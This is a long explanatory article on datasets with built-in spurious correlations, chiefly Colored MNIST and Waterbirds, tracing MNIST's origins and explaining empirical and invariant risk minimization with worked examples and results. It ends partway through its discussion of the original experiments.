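# Colored MNIST and Waterbirds: datasets with built-in spurious correlations for testing robustness to distribution shift

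## What is a spurious correlation, and why build one into a dataset on purpose?

Researchers use the image datasets Colored MNIST and Waterbirds to test whether machine learning models rely on a clue that goes along with the right answer in the training data but stops doing so later. The clue is the colour of a handwritten digit in Colored MNIST and the scenery behind a bird in Waterbirds. Both were put there deliberately, but models also rely on such clues in ordinary photographs.

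### Cows on the beach

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019), the paper that introduced Colored MNIST, explains the problem with a thought experiment. Someone trains a neural network to tell cows from camels using labeled photographs, in which most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The network then misclassifies easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it had minimized its training error by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. The change from pasture photographs to beach photographs is a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the data developers train a model on and the data they later test or use it on.

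The camels were invented for that paper, but the cow example is real. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of cows through a commercial image-labelling service. It labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but for cows on a beach, its five most confident labels included water and seashore and no animal. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) goes beyond a few pictures to test the effect of backgrounds systematically. Bersch, Tran and Roig cut objects out of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and pasted them onto backgrounds ranging from closely related to unrelated. All 35 models lost accuracy as the background became less related, by roughly 9 to 19 percentage points across the full range. When the object was erased, leaving only the background, six representative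 models still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

Ordinary training makes this outcome likely. The standard procedure, empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the model parameters $\theta$ that make the average error on the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

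Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, and $\ell$ a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. No part of the formula distinguishes a cow from the grass under it. According to *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), ERM will favour a misleading clue when it both correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn than what the label describes. A patch of green is presumably easier to learn than the shape of a cow.

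Testing a model on more data like its training data does not reveal that it relies on a spurious correlation. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout. When the shapes were moved to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify by location. At least three features could be used to classify the training images: shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and location. Rules based on each of these would score the same on a test set with the same layout, so telling them apart requires a test set on which they give different answers.

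### What counts as spurious

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, because it arose by chance or because a third factor causes both variables. Machine learning researchers mostly use the term differently. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers on spurious correlations and found only 12 that used a causal definition. The most common criterion, used in 126 papers, was whether the correlation carries over to new data. A correlation can be spurious in the statistical sense and still carry over. In Bell and Wang's example, the moon's phase drives both the tides and the brightness of the night, so the link between them is spurious to a statistician, but it is stable and a good basis for prediction.

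Arjovsky and colleagues use the predictive sense, in which a correlation is spurious when nobody expects it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends on where the model will be used. If a farmer only ever photographs cattle on one pasture, a model could rely on the grass for years without trouble. Bell and Wang argue that the label "spurious" usually reflects what a developer wants from the model and is rarely a property of the data. They seem right, and this matters here because the maker of an artificial dataset decides which correlations count as spurious.

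A core feature is the part of the input that defines the label, such as the body of the cow. A spurious feature merely accompanies it, such as the pasture. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) makes the same distinction, treating limbs as core for the class "dog" and treating food, a vase or flowers that often appear next to an object as spurious. Spurious features can still be useful. In *Spawrious* (2023), a dataset of dog breeds on misleading backgrounds, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues point out that people use context too, and they count a spurious feature as harmful when it is enough on its own to trigger a prediction with the object absent. In the experiments by Bersch and colleagues, showing models the object on a plain background lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 points compared with the original photograph, so a model that ignores backgrounds altogether may lose some accuracy on ordinary pictures.

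Several sets of photographs might reveal which features are spurious even when a single set cannot. An environment (also called a domain) is a set of examples collected or generated under one condition, such as one country, hospital or camera. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine that green pasture appears in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. The link between cows and green is strong in both countries but varies in strength, while the link between cows and their shape stays the same. ERM pools the two sets and loses that information. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method that gives their paper its title, tries to keep it by looking for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. Such methods are called invariance methods.

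### How a good average hides a bad group

A group is the set of examples that share the same label and the same spurious feature. Two animals and two backgrounds make four groups. The numbers below are invented for illustration and describe a classifier that relies heavily on the background, tested on 1,000 photographs.

| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 475 | 469 | 98.7% |
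| Camel on sand | 475 | 466 | 98.1% |
| Camel on grass | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| Cow on sand | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The classifier's average accuracy is 95%, but it gets four out of five cows on sand wrong. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group it handles worst, is 20%. A second classifier that ignores the animal and answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand would also get exactly 950 photographs right, so its average accuracy would be the same, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

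Now suppose we test both classifiers on equal numbers of photographs from each group. The kinds of photograph are the same as before, and only their proportions have changed. The first classifier's accuracy drops to about 64%, and the second's drops to 50%, which is chance. If the proportions are reversed, so that 95% of the photographs go against the old pattern, the first falls to about 33% and the second to 5%.

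Gaps of this size occur in practice. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced Waterbirds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. In the same paper, they trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour correlates with gender. With ERM, the network's accuracy was 94.8% on average but 41.1% on the worst of the four groups. On the training photographs, its accuracy was at least 99.9% in every group, so the gap did not appear during training.

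Much newer models show a related pattern. *CueClash* (2026) tested how frontier vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, judge which of two objects is closer to a third. A cue in the flat picture points to the wrong answer in 119 of the 600 photographs, and the models made 74 to 98% of their errors on those photographs.

### Two ways for the test data to differ

In the table, the thing that moves between training and test is the link between background and animal. Test data can also differ in another way: the pictures may simply look new. A classifier that has seen cows on grass and sand might face cows in snow, or pencil drawings of cows. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, call the change in the link correlation shift and the change in appearance diversity shift, and they give a measure of each. For a feature $z$ with a short list of possible values, such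 as a background, their integrals become sums:

$$D_{\mathrm{cor}} = \tfrac12 \sum_{z \in T} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)} \sum_{y} \left| p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z) \right|$$

$$D_{\mathrm{div}} = \tfrac12 \sum_{z \in S} \left| p(z) - q(z) \right|$$

Here $p$ stands for probabilities in the training data and $q$ for probabilities in the test data. $T$ contains the backgrounds that occur in both, and $S$ contains those that occur in only one. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

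In training data with the table's proportions, half the photographs show grass and half show sand, and 95% of the grass photographs show cows. If the test data keep the same split but reverse the link between cows and grass, so that only 5% of the grass photographs show cows, correlation shift is 0.9 and diversity shift is 0. If every test photograph shows snow instead, diversity shift is 1 and correlation shift is 0.

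Real datasets do not list the values of $z$, so Ye, Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish training images from test images and applied their measures to the features it learned. Most datasets showed almost entirely one type of shift. Correlation shift dominates in Colored MNIST, while diversity shift dominates in PACS, a collection in which a model may train on cartoons and be tested on photographs.

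Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, make much the same division by writing the probability of seeing label $y$ together with attribute $a$ as $p(y \mid a)\,p(a)$. The first factor changes when a spurious correlation breaks, and the second changes when a colour or background is missing from the training data. In the first case, a training method can in principle give more weight to the rare examples, such as the 25 cows on sand in the table. In the second, it has no examples to learn from, since the table has no cows in snow.

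The two kinds of shift can also interact. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) found that unfamiliar-looking test data can reduce a model's reliance on spurious features, in tests that included skin cancer images. The researchers had expected the opposite.

### Why build the correlation by hand

Finding spurious correlations in existing data is laborious. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) started with 55,911 questions about pictures, of which the model GPT-4o got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o itself attributed 1,717 of those errors to a spurious correlation. Human reviewers agreed in 194 cases, and 124 of these passed a final check in which several models answered questions about generated pictures with and without the suspect feature. Researchers who build in the correlation themselves, by coloring digits or pasting in backgrounds,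 can skip this search because they already know which feature is core and which is spurious in every image.

Dataset builders can also set the strength of the correlation. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) names precise adjustment as the main advantage of synthetic data over natural data. In the simpler version of the task in Lynch and colleagues' dataset, each breed appears on its own misleading background in 97% of images in one training environment and 87% in the other. The remaining images share a neutral background. The percentages differ on purpose, to provide a signal that an invariance method should be able to detect.

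Researchers can also reverse the correlation at test time, as in Colored MNIST, which makes a bad score easy to interpret. With two equally common labels, a model that has learned nothing scores about 50%. A score far below that is hard to explain by blurry images or bad luck, and suggests that the model still relies on the spurious feature, which now predicts the wrong label.

Editing images lets researchers change one thing at a time, but natural shifts usually change several at once, which makes the cause of an error harder to identify. Beery and colleagues also trained a classifier on pictures from motion-triggered wildlife cameras, and its error rose from 19% at familiar camera sites to 41% at new ones. The new backgrounds were probably not the only cause, since error still rose from 8% to almost 20% when they cropped the pictures tightly around the animals. Lighting and camera type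 also differ from site to site, and it is hard to say how much each contributes.

In *WILDS*, a benchmark of shifts from real applications, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) say that synthetic shifts make clean, controlled experiments possible, but warn that robustness to them need not carry over to the shifts that occur in use. Yang and colleagues call the earlier benchmarks "contrived". Geirhos and colleagues retell the case of a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, partly by a metal token in the image, and did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals outside its training data. Nobody had put the token there to mislead a model or told the developers to look for it. Whether a training method that learns to ignore a digit's colour would also have learned to ignore the token is an empirical question, which researchers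 can test by scoring the same methods on both synthetic and real shifts.

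## What is MNIST, and how was it made?

Colored MNIST is an edited version of MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of the handwritten digits 0 to 9. Developers train a model on 60,000 of them and test it on the other 10,000. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, and each pixel is a whole number from 0 (blank) to 255 (full ink), so the model receives 784 numbers and outputs one of ten digits. Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges made MNIST in 1994 from handwriting collected by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in order to get rid of a distribution shift.

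### Census workers and high-school students

In the late 1980s, the US Census Bureau asked NIST to help it evaluate claims that machines could read handwriting. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) describes the competition that followed. The training digits came from forms returned by 2,100 of the Bureau's 3,400 permanent field workers. The test digits came from similar forms that 500 high-school students filled in during class.

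Many competitors did much worse on the test than they had expected. *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, reports that these competitors had measured error rates below 1% on digits held back from the training data. The paper calls the students "uncooperative". After the competition, NIST trained one type of classifier on each group of writers separately and tested it on both groups, always using writers who were not in the training data.

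| Training writers | Error on employees' digits | Error on students' digits |
|---|---|---|
| 450 employees | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| 450 students | 3.5% | 3.8% |

The classifier trained on employees made four times as many errors on the students' digits as on other employees' digits. The one trained on students did about equally well on both groups, which suggests that the students' writing was more varied and included most of the employees' styles. Sevens with a bar through the stem, for example, were far more common among the students. Kodak, one of the competitors, entered two systems that were identical except that one had crossed sevens added to its training data. Adding them reduced the error from 4.7% to 4.1%.

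It is less clear that the writers caused the gap. NIST used different software to cut the digits out of the two sets of forms, and the older program, used for the employees' forms, often failed on characters that touched or overlapped. It produced 53,449 digits from 500 employees' forms, while the newer program produced 58,646 from the 500 students' forms. The employees' digits may therefore look tidy partly because the older program left out messy ones. Wilkinson and colleagues say they have not proven that the difference in writers is responsible, and add that the students' letters, unlike their digits, were not clearly harder than the employees'. As with the wildlife cameras in the previous section, a natural shift had changed more than one thing at once.

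The two groups' digits look different on average. *Computing Marginal and Conditional Divergences between Decomposable Models with Applications* (2023) used these digits to test a method for locating differences between datasets, and reports that the employees' digits are more slanted. For the digit 1, the method found large changes at the top and bottom of the image and little change in the middle, as expected if the same stroke were tilted.

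### Mixing the writers

The makers of MNIST had a practical objection to NIST's arrangement. They matched a classifier's complexity to the amount and complexity of the training data, and the theory behind that procedure assumes that the test data come from the same distribution. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, makes the more general objection that the result of an experiment should not depend on which part of the data is used for training.

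So they put the first 250 students' digits into a new training set and the other 250 students' digits into a new test set, nearly 30,000 digits each. They then added employees' digits until each set contained 60,000, and made sure that no writer appeared in both. For their experiments they used only 10,000 of the test digits, about half written by students and half by employees, and these became the standard test set.

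*EMNIST* (2017), which extends MNIST to handwritten letters, also mixes the two groups of writers. NIST's documentation suggested keeping the students' digits for testing. The paper acknowledges that this has merit because the students' writing is harder, but questions whether the two groups are similar enough.

Arjovsky and colleagues use MNIST to illustrate how mixing makes the training and test data more alike but discards information about what stays stable from one writer to another. They point out that researchers shuffle data, which does not happen in nature. Before the mixing, researchers could have treated the employees and the students as two environments and used an invariance method to look for features that predict the digit equally well in both. The mixed training set does not mark which group each digit came from. Léon Bottou co-wrote both this criticism and the paper by LeCun,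 Jackel and colleagues that explains the reasons for mixing. The two positions are compatible because mixing helps when comparing classifiers under fixed conditions, but not when studying what happens as conditions change.

### From a scanned form to 784 numbers

NIST's images were 128 by 128 pixels, and every pixel was either black or white. LeCun, Cortes and Burges first shrank each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels while keeping its proportions. Each pixel in the small image covers several pixels of the large one, so it gets a shade of grey that depends on how much of its area is ink. For example, if it covers 16 old pixels and 4 of them are ink, its value is about 64 out of 255. This is called anti-aliasing, and it keeps slanted and curved strokes from looking jagged.

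They then placed the small image in a 28 by 28 frame so that the digit's centre of mass was in the middle. If $I(r,c)$ is the value of the pixel in row $r$ and column $c$, the centre of mass is the average position of the ink:

$$(\bar r, \bar c) = \frac{\sum_{r,c} I(r,c)\,(r,c)}{\sum_{r,c} I(r,c)}$$

A 7 has much of its ink in the top bar, so this rule puts it slightly lower in the frame than centring it by its outline would. LeCun and colleagues note that some methods, such as those that compare a new image with stored examples pixel by pixel, make fewer errors when the digits are centred by their outline.

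### Tracing the digits back to their writers

The makers' published description left out details, such as how to crop the original images and how to round the centre of mass, and the exact procedure was eventually lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed it. They processed NIST's images according to the description, looked for pairs of old and new images that matched down to the grey pixels at the edges of strokes, and used the mismatches to correct their code. Their first attempt produced one zero too many and one eight too few. The extra zero was a duplicate that the makers had removed.

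The fifth reconstruction matched MNIST closely enough to identify the source of every digit, including its writer. Apart from 147 training images that were offset by one pixel, at least three quarters of the reconstructed training images differed from the originals by no more than one grey level in any pixel. Yadav and Bottou called the result QMNIST. It also includes the 50,000 test digits that MNIST's makers prepared but never distributed.

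Nobody had been able to tune a model on these lost digits, so Yadav and Bottou could use them to check whether 25 years of experiments on the same 10,000 test images had made published results misleading. They trained a range of classifiers on the original training set. In the table, LeNet-5 is a neural network from the 1990s, ResNet-18 is a more modern one, and the last row is a combination of three modern networks.

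| Classifier | Error on the standard 10,000 | Error on the lost 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| Combined networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Every classifier did slightly worse on the lost digits, but the order stayed almost the same. Yadav and Bottou explain the stable order by the fact that all the classifiers face the same test images. Let $n_{12}$ be the number of images that only classifier 1 gets wrong, and $n_{21}$ the number that only classifier 2 gets wrong. Classifier 1 is worse, with 95% confidence, if

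$$n_{12} - n_{21} \ge 1.7\sqrt{n_{12} + n_{21}}$$

In their example, classifier 1 makes 200 errors on 10,000 images and classifier 2 makes 170. Taken separately, the error rates are 2.0% and 1.7%, each with a margin of about 0.3 points, so the true rates could be equal. But if $n_{12}$ is 40 and $n_{21}$ is 10, the difference of 30 is well above the threshold of 12. The difference would still be significant if this were one of 4,545 such comparisons on the same test set.

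Overuse of the test set may not explain the whole gap between the two columns. The tracing showed that the second half of the standard test set, 4,999 images, came from only 48 Census employees with very clean handwriting. The employees' digits among the lost 50,000 came from many more people and may be harder. (The makers' own page mistakenly describes the first 5,000 images as the easy ones.) Either way, the gap is small. LeNet-5 was about a quarter of a percentage point less accurate on the lost digits, whereas NIST's classifier had dropped about five points from employees to students. The classifiers differ, so the comparison is rough, but it supports Yadav and Bottou's conclusion that a shift in the data is far more dangerous than overusing a test set.

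They also found a rounding error that leaves the average MNIST digit half a pixel off centre. A network trained on corrected images does substantially worse on the standard test set, whose digits are still off centre. A shift too small for most people to notice can therefore raise the error rate.

Other researchers have since used the writer records. *Multiple Instance Verification* (2024) used them to build a handwriting verification task in which a network compares one digit with a set of 3 to 25 others and is tested on writers whose digits it has never seen. Wagstaff (2026), in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, assembled ZIP codes, check amounts and clock times, each using digits from one writer. The best network tested misread 0.83% of single MNIST digits but 2.99% of five-digit ZIP codes.

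If errors were independent and equally likely for every digit, a single-digit error rate of 0.83% would cause $1-(1-0.0083)^5$, or about 4.1%, of ZIP codes to be misread. Wagstaff, who found the same kind of gap for another classifier, suggests that it arises partly because ZIP codes contain different proportions of the ten digits. The writers probably matter too. MNIST had already used all 500 students, so Wagstaff could add only Census employees, and only about one in seven of the ZIP codes' writers was a student. Students wrote half the digits in MNIST's test set, so the new test contains a larger share of the employees' easier handwriting. This reverses the original NIST shift, in which the test handwriting was harder than the training handwriting.

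### Why MNIST suits experiments with misleading clues

MNIST is no longer very useful for comparing how well classifiers read digits. In 1999, the error rates on LeCun's list of results ranged from 12% for a simple linear classifier down to 0.7%. Wagstaff reports that the best accuracy since then is 99.87%, or 13 errors in 10,000 images. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says that researchers widely consider the dataset too easy.

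Because MNIST is easy, it suits experiments on spurious correlations. If a network classifies plain digits almost perfectly but fails once someone has added a misleading colour, the shapes cannot have been too hard for it, so the colour is the most likely cause. With a difficult dataset, it would be harder to tell whether a network relies on the spurious feature or never learned the core feature. MNIST is also small, at about 47 million pixel values for the whole training set, so researchers can easily repeat an experiment with many settings and random starting points.

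The images also have no colour, and the area around the digit is empty, so a researcher can add a new feature by tinting the digit or filling in the background without changing the digit's shape. The researcher then controls exactly how strongly colour correlates with the label. Handwriting style is unlikely to interfere much. As Wagstaff notes, NIST asked each person for 13 examples of every digit on its form, so recognising a writer's style should do little to help a model identify the digit.

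Researchers had altered MNIST in other ways before anyone used colour as this kind of misleading clue. In Rotated MNIST, each environment contains digits turned by a different angle, and a model is tested on an angle missing from its training data. Other versions replace the empty background with random noise or pieces of photographs. *MNIST-C* (2019) tests models on digits damaged in 15 ways, selected from 31 candidates that included blur, noise and superimposed zigzags. The 15 were chosen because they cause different kinds of failure and leave the digit readable to a person.

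These versions mostly test for diversity shift, because the test images look unfamiliar. In Rotated MNIST, a 3 and an 8 in the same environment are turned by the same angle, so the angle doesn't help a model predict the label. In Colored MNIST, however, colour is correlated with the label by design.

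## How is colour turned into a misleading clue in Colored MNIST?

Arjovsky and colleagues turned MNIST into a two-class problem in which colour predicts the label better than shape does during training, and usually predicts the wrong label in the test. Their recipe handles each image separately:

1. Give the image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with a probability of 25%. The result is the final label, which counts as the right answer in both training and testing.
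3. Pick red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, then swap the colour with a probability that depends on the environment: 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

A handwritten 7 in the first training environment has a preliminary label of 1. If step 2 flips that label to 0, the 7 has an 80% chance of being green. If it is green, a model that recognises the 7 and predicts 1 is wrong, while a model that predicts 0 for anything green is right. Colour has this advantage because step 3 bases it on the final label, including any flip, whereas the shape of the 7 doesn't show whether its label was flipped.

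The table shows how often each outcome occurs among 7s. The third column of figures pools the two training environments in equal parts.

| Outcome for a 7 | Training 1 | Training 2 | Pooled training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1, red | 60% | 67.5% | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| Label 1, green | 15% | 7.5% | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| Label 0, green | 20% | 22.5% | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| Label 0, red | 5% | 2.5% | 3.75% | 22.5% |

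Shape predicts the label correctly in the first two rows, which add up to 75% in every column. Colour predicts it correctly in the first and third rows, which add up to 80%, 90%, 85% and 10% across the four columns.

Papers often call these last figures correlations. For example, *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) gives the correlation between colour and label as 0.8 and 0.9 in training and 0.1 in the test. Strictly, these are the proportions of images on which colour and label match. If $p$ is that proportion and the two labels are equally common, the correlation coefficient is $2p-1$, which gives 0.6, 0.8 and −0.8. Colour is therefore as informative in the test environment as in the second training environment, but in the opposite direction, whereas a correlation of 0.1 would make it nearly useless.

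### Details from the code

The code that Arjovsky and colleagues released shows how the data is split, which the paper leaves out. It uses only MNIST's 60,000 training images, not the standard test set. It shuffles the first 50,000 and assigns them alternately to the two training environments, 25,000 each. The remaining 10,000 become the test environment.

The code also keeps only every second row and column of pixels, which shrinks each image to 14 by 14. It stores the image twice, as a red channel and a green channel, and colours the digit by setting one of the two to zero, while the background stays black. The model therefore receives 2 × 14 × 14 = 392 numbers.

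The code reverses the paper's numbering of both labels and colours, using 1 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for green. Because both are reversed, low digits are mostly green in training under either numbering. Le, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025) use the code's numbering in *Invariant Learning with Annotation-free Environments*, which can confuse readers who compare the papers.

The code draws the random flips once, before training begins, so an image with a flipped label keeps it for the whole run. This helps explain the training scores below.

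### Why the best training rule follows colour

ERM looks for the rule with the lowest average error on the pooled training data. Shape and colour agree on about two thirds of those images, so only the others matter for choosing between them. A green 7 is one of the others, since its shape points to label 1 and its colour to label 0. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the colour is right:

$$P(y=0 \mid \text{7, green}) = \frac{0.25 \times 0.85}{0.25 \times 0.85 + 0.75 \times 0.15} = \frac{0.2125}{0.325} \approx 0.65$$

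The same calculation applies to every digit whose shape and colour disagree, so the best classifier follows colour in all of these cases. Where shape and colour agree, they give the same prediction, so the classifier can ignore shape. Such a classifier is right on 85% of new images with the pooled training proportions and on 10% of test images. Creager and colleagues note that ERM would still focus on colour even with infinite data.

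Even in the first training environment alone, colour predicts the label better than the digit's shape does. When the two point to different labels, colour is right about 57% of the time there, but less than 4% of the time in the test environment.

A rule that uses only shape is right 75% of the time in all three environments. That is the usual ceiling for Colored MNIST, although someone who knew about the reversal could score 90% on the test environment by answering the opposite of what the colour suggests. A test score clearly above 75% would therefore be a sign that information about the test environment had leaked into training or tuning.

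Whether a model should rely on shape alone depends on where it will be used. If colour matched the label 80 to 90% of the time everywhere, a colour rule would always be at least 80% accurate, and ignoring colour would be a mistake. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, give a condition under which the invariant rule (here, shape alone) is the best choice for the worst case. Roughly, every possible environment must have a modified version, also possible, in which the remaining features give no information about the label beyond what the invariant feature gives. Their example is a dog photographed on grass and then again, in the same light and wind, in front of a green screen. The Colored MNIST equivalent is an environment that assigns colours by coin toss. The 2019 recipe does not include one, but anyone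 who accepts a test environment with reversed colours would presumably accept it as possible.

### Why a quarter of the labels are wrong

Colored MNIST flips a quarter of the labels so that colour predicts the training labels better than shape does. Without the flips, shape would predict the label perfectly and colour only 85% of the time, so the rule with the lowest training error would use shape. ERM would then be likely to learn shape, and the dataset would no longer separate ERM from IRM. In general, colour is the better training clue only if the label flip rate is higher than the pooled colour flip rate, here 25% against 15%.

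Creager and colleagues tested this by varying the label noise while keeping the colours as in the original recipe. With less than 10% noise, ERM did well in the test. With more than 20%, it learned colour and failed. The calculated point at which ERM switches to colour is 15%, and ERM was already behind IRM between 10% and 20%.

The sweep also exposed a weakness in the researchers' own method, EIIL, which infers environments instead of taking them from the dataset. EIIL first trains an ordinary ERM model, then divides the training images into two sets so that the relationship between the model's predictions and the labels differs as much as possible between them. If the ERM model relies on colour, the colour matches the label in most images in one set and few in the other. EIIL then uses IRM to train the final model on the two sets. This works well at the standard noise level. At low noise,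 however, the ERM model learns shape, so EIIL splits the images by the wrong feature and the final model fails. When Creager and colleagues replaced the ERM model with a hand-written colour rule, the method did well at every noise level.

ERM fails on Colored MNIST because the core feature is less reliable than the spurious one. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss how common this is in practice in an imaginary dialogue between two students at the end of their paper. One student argues that when people label photographs, the picture nearly determines the label, and the other concludes that ERM then has a good chance of succeeding. The second student also describes a case closer to Colored MNIST, in which the input is an X-ray and the label is the result of a biopsy of the same patient. There, even a perfect reading of the image may leave the answer uncertain, and a marker that accompanies the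 diagnosis could easily predict it better than the tissue does. The cow photographs in the first section are an example of human labelling. ERM can still fail on them, but mostly because backgrounds are easier to learn or because the exceptions are rare, and Colored MNIST was not built to test either problem.

### What IRM tries to do

As with the cow pictures from two countries, the link between colour and label varies in strength between the training environments, while the link between shape and label does not. To exploit this, IRM looks for a representation $\Phi$, a function that turns an image into features, such that a single classifier $w$ on top of those features is the best possible one in every training environment at once:

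$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

Here $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, and $w \circ \Phi$ means applying $\Phi$ first and then $w$. Under the constraint, replacing $w$ with a different classifier cannot lower the loss in any environment. For the usual loss functions, this means that images with the same features must have the same average label in every environment.

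If $\Phi$ outputs only the colour, it violates the constraint, because red images have label 1 in 80% of cases in one environment and 90% in the other. If $\Phi$ outputs only whether the digit is low or high, it satisfies the constraint, because high digits have label 1 in 75% of cases in both environments. A $\Phi$ that gives the same output for every image also satisfies the constraint, but the classifier then makes the same prediction for every image. IRM therefore minimizes the loss as well as imposing the constraint.

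The constrained problem is hard to solve, because every constraint contains an optimization problem of its own. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, recast it as a game in which each environment controls one classifier and all of them predict with the average. The equilibria of this game, in which no environment can lower its loss by changing its own classifier, correspond exactly to the invariant predictors under a mild assumption about the kind of classifier. Arjovsky and colleagues took a shortcut instead. Their practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier to the number 1 and turns the constraint into a penalty:

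$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right]$$

In this version $\Phi$ outputs a single score, positive for label 1 and negative for label 0, whose size indicates confidence. Multiplying all scores by a $w$ slightly above 1 makes the model more confident, and a $w$ slightly below 1 makes it less so. If either change would reduce the loss in some environment, the gradient there is not zero and the model incurs a penalty. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, and setting it to 0 reduces the method to ERM.

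For Colored MNIST the penalty is easy to work out by hand. Let a colour rule give red images the score $a$ and green images the score $-a$, so that its stated confidence is $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. If colour matches the label in a proportion $q^e$ of the images, then with the standard logistic loss the gradient is

$$a\,\big(\sigma(a) - q^e\big)$$

ERM would give the colour rule a confidence of 0.85, which means $a \approx 1.73$. The rule is then too confident in the first environment (gradient 0.087) and not confident enough in the second (gradient −0.087). Its gradient is zero in both environments only when $a = 0$, which amounts to guessing. A shape rule with a confidence of 0.75 has a gradient of zero in both environments.

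The colour rule has the lower average loss, 0.42 against 0.56, so the objective favours it when $\lambda$ is small. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 19, the objective favours the other rule. In the code that accompanies the paper by Creager and colleagues, $\lambda$ is 1 for the first 190 steps and then jumps to about 191,000, far above that threshold, for the other 311.

The evidence that IRM works on Colored MNIST is experimental. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that linear models that are invariant across the training environments are invariant in general if there are enough sufficiently varied environments, and the number required grows with the number of features. They tried to extend the result to nonlinear models but failed. The Colored MNIST experiment uses two training environments and a nonlinear network, so the proof does not guarantee that IRM will work there.

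### The original results

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks on the two training environments, ten times for each method. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over these runs. The greyscale model is an ordinary ERM network that receives the images without colour. It serves as an "oracle" for comparison, because removing colour requires knowing in advance which feature to ignore.

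| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2% | 17.1 ± 0.6% |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9% | 66.9 ± 2.5% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2% | 73.0 ± 0.4% |
| Best invariant rule (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

In the first row, ERM's training score of 87.4% can exceed the 85% calculated above for the best possible rule because that limit applies to new images, while the training score comes from the same 50,000 images the network learned from. With the settings in Creager and colleagues' code, the network has about 306,000 adjustable parameters, enough to memorize some of the images whose colour and label do not match, especially as those labels stay the same throughout the run. Luck is an implausible explanation, since in 50,000 images the proportion whose colour matches the label would typically differ from 85% by less than 0.2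 points.

ERM's test score is also higher than the 10% that a rule based only on colour would get. A network has to use something other than colour to memorize exceptions, and some of what it learns probably also applies to new images. A model would score about 17% if it followed shape on one in nine of the test images where shape and colour disagree, and colour on the rest. Creager and colleagues repeated the experiment and got 86.3% in training and 13.8% in the test, both closer to the calculated values.

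Le and colleagues took the next-to-last-layer activations of an ERM network trained on this data, for all training images, and grouped them into eight clusters with a standard clustering algorithm. Within clusters, 99.99% of images shared the same colour, and 85.13% shared the same label. Sorting by colour alone would produce almost exactly the same label percentage. This is more direct evidence than the accuracy figures that the network had organised the images by colour.

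The greyscale model falls two points short of the ceiling because it misreads some digits. If a colour-blind model identifies a proportion $a$ of the digits correctly as low or high, its expected score on the noisy labels is

$$0.75\,a + 0.25\,(1-a) = 0.25 + 0.5\,a$$

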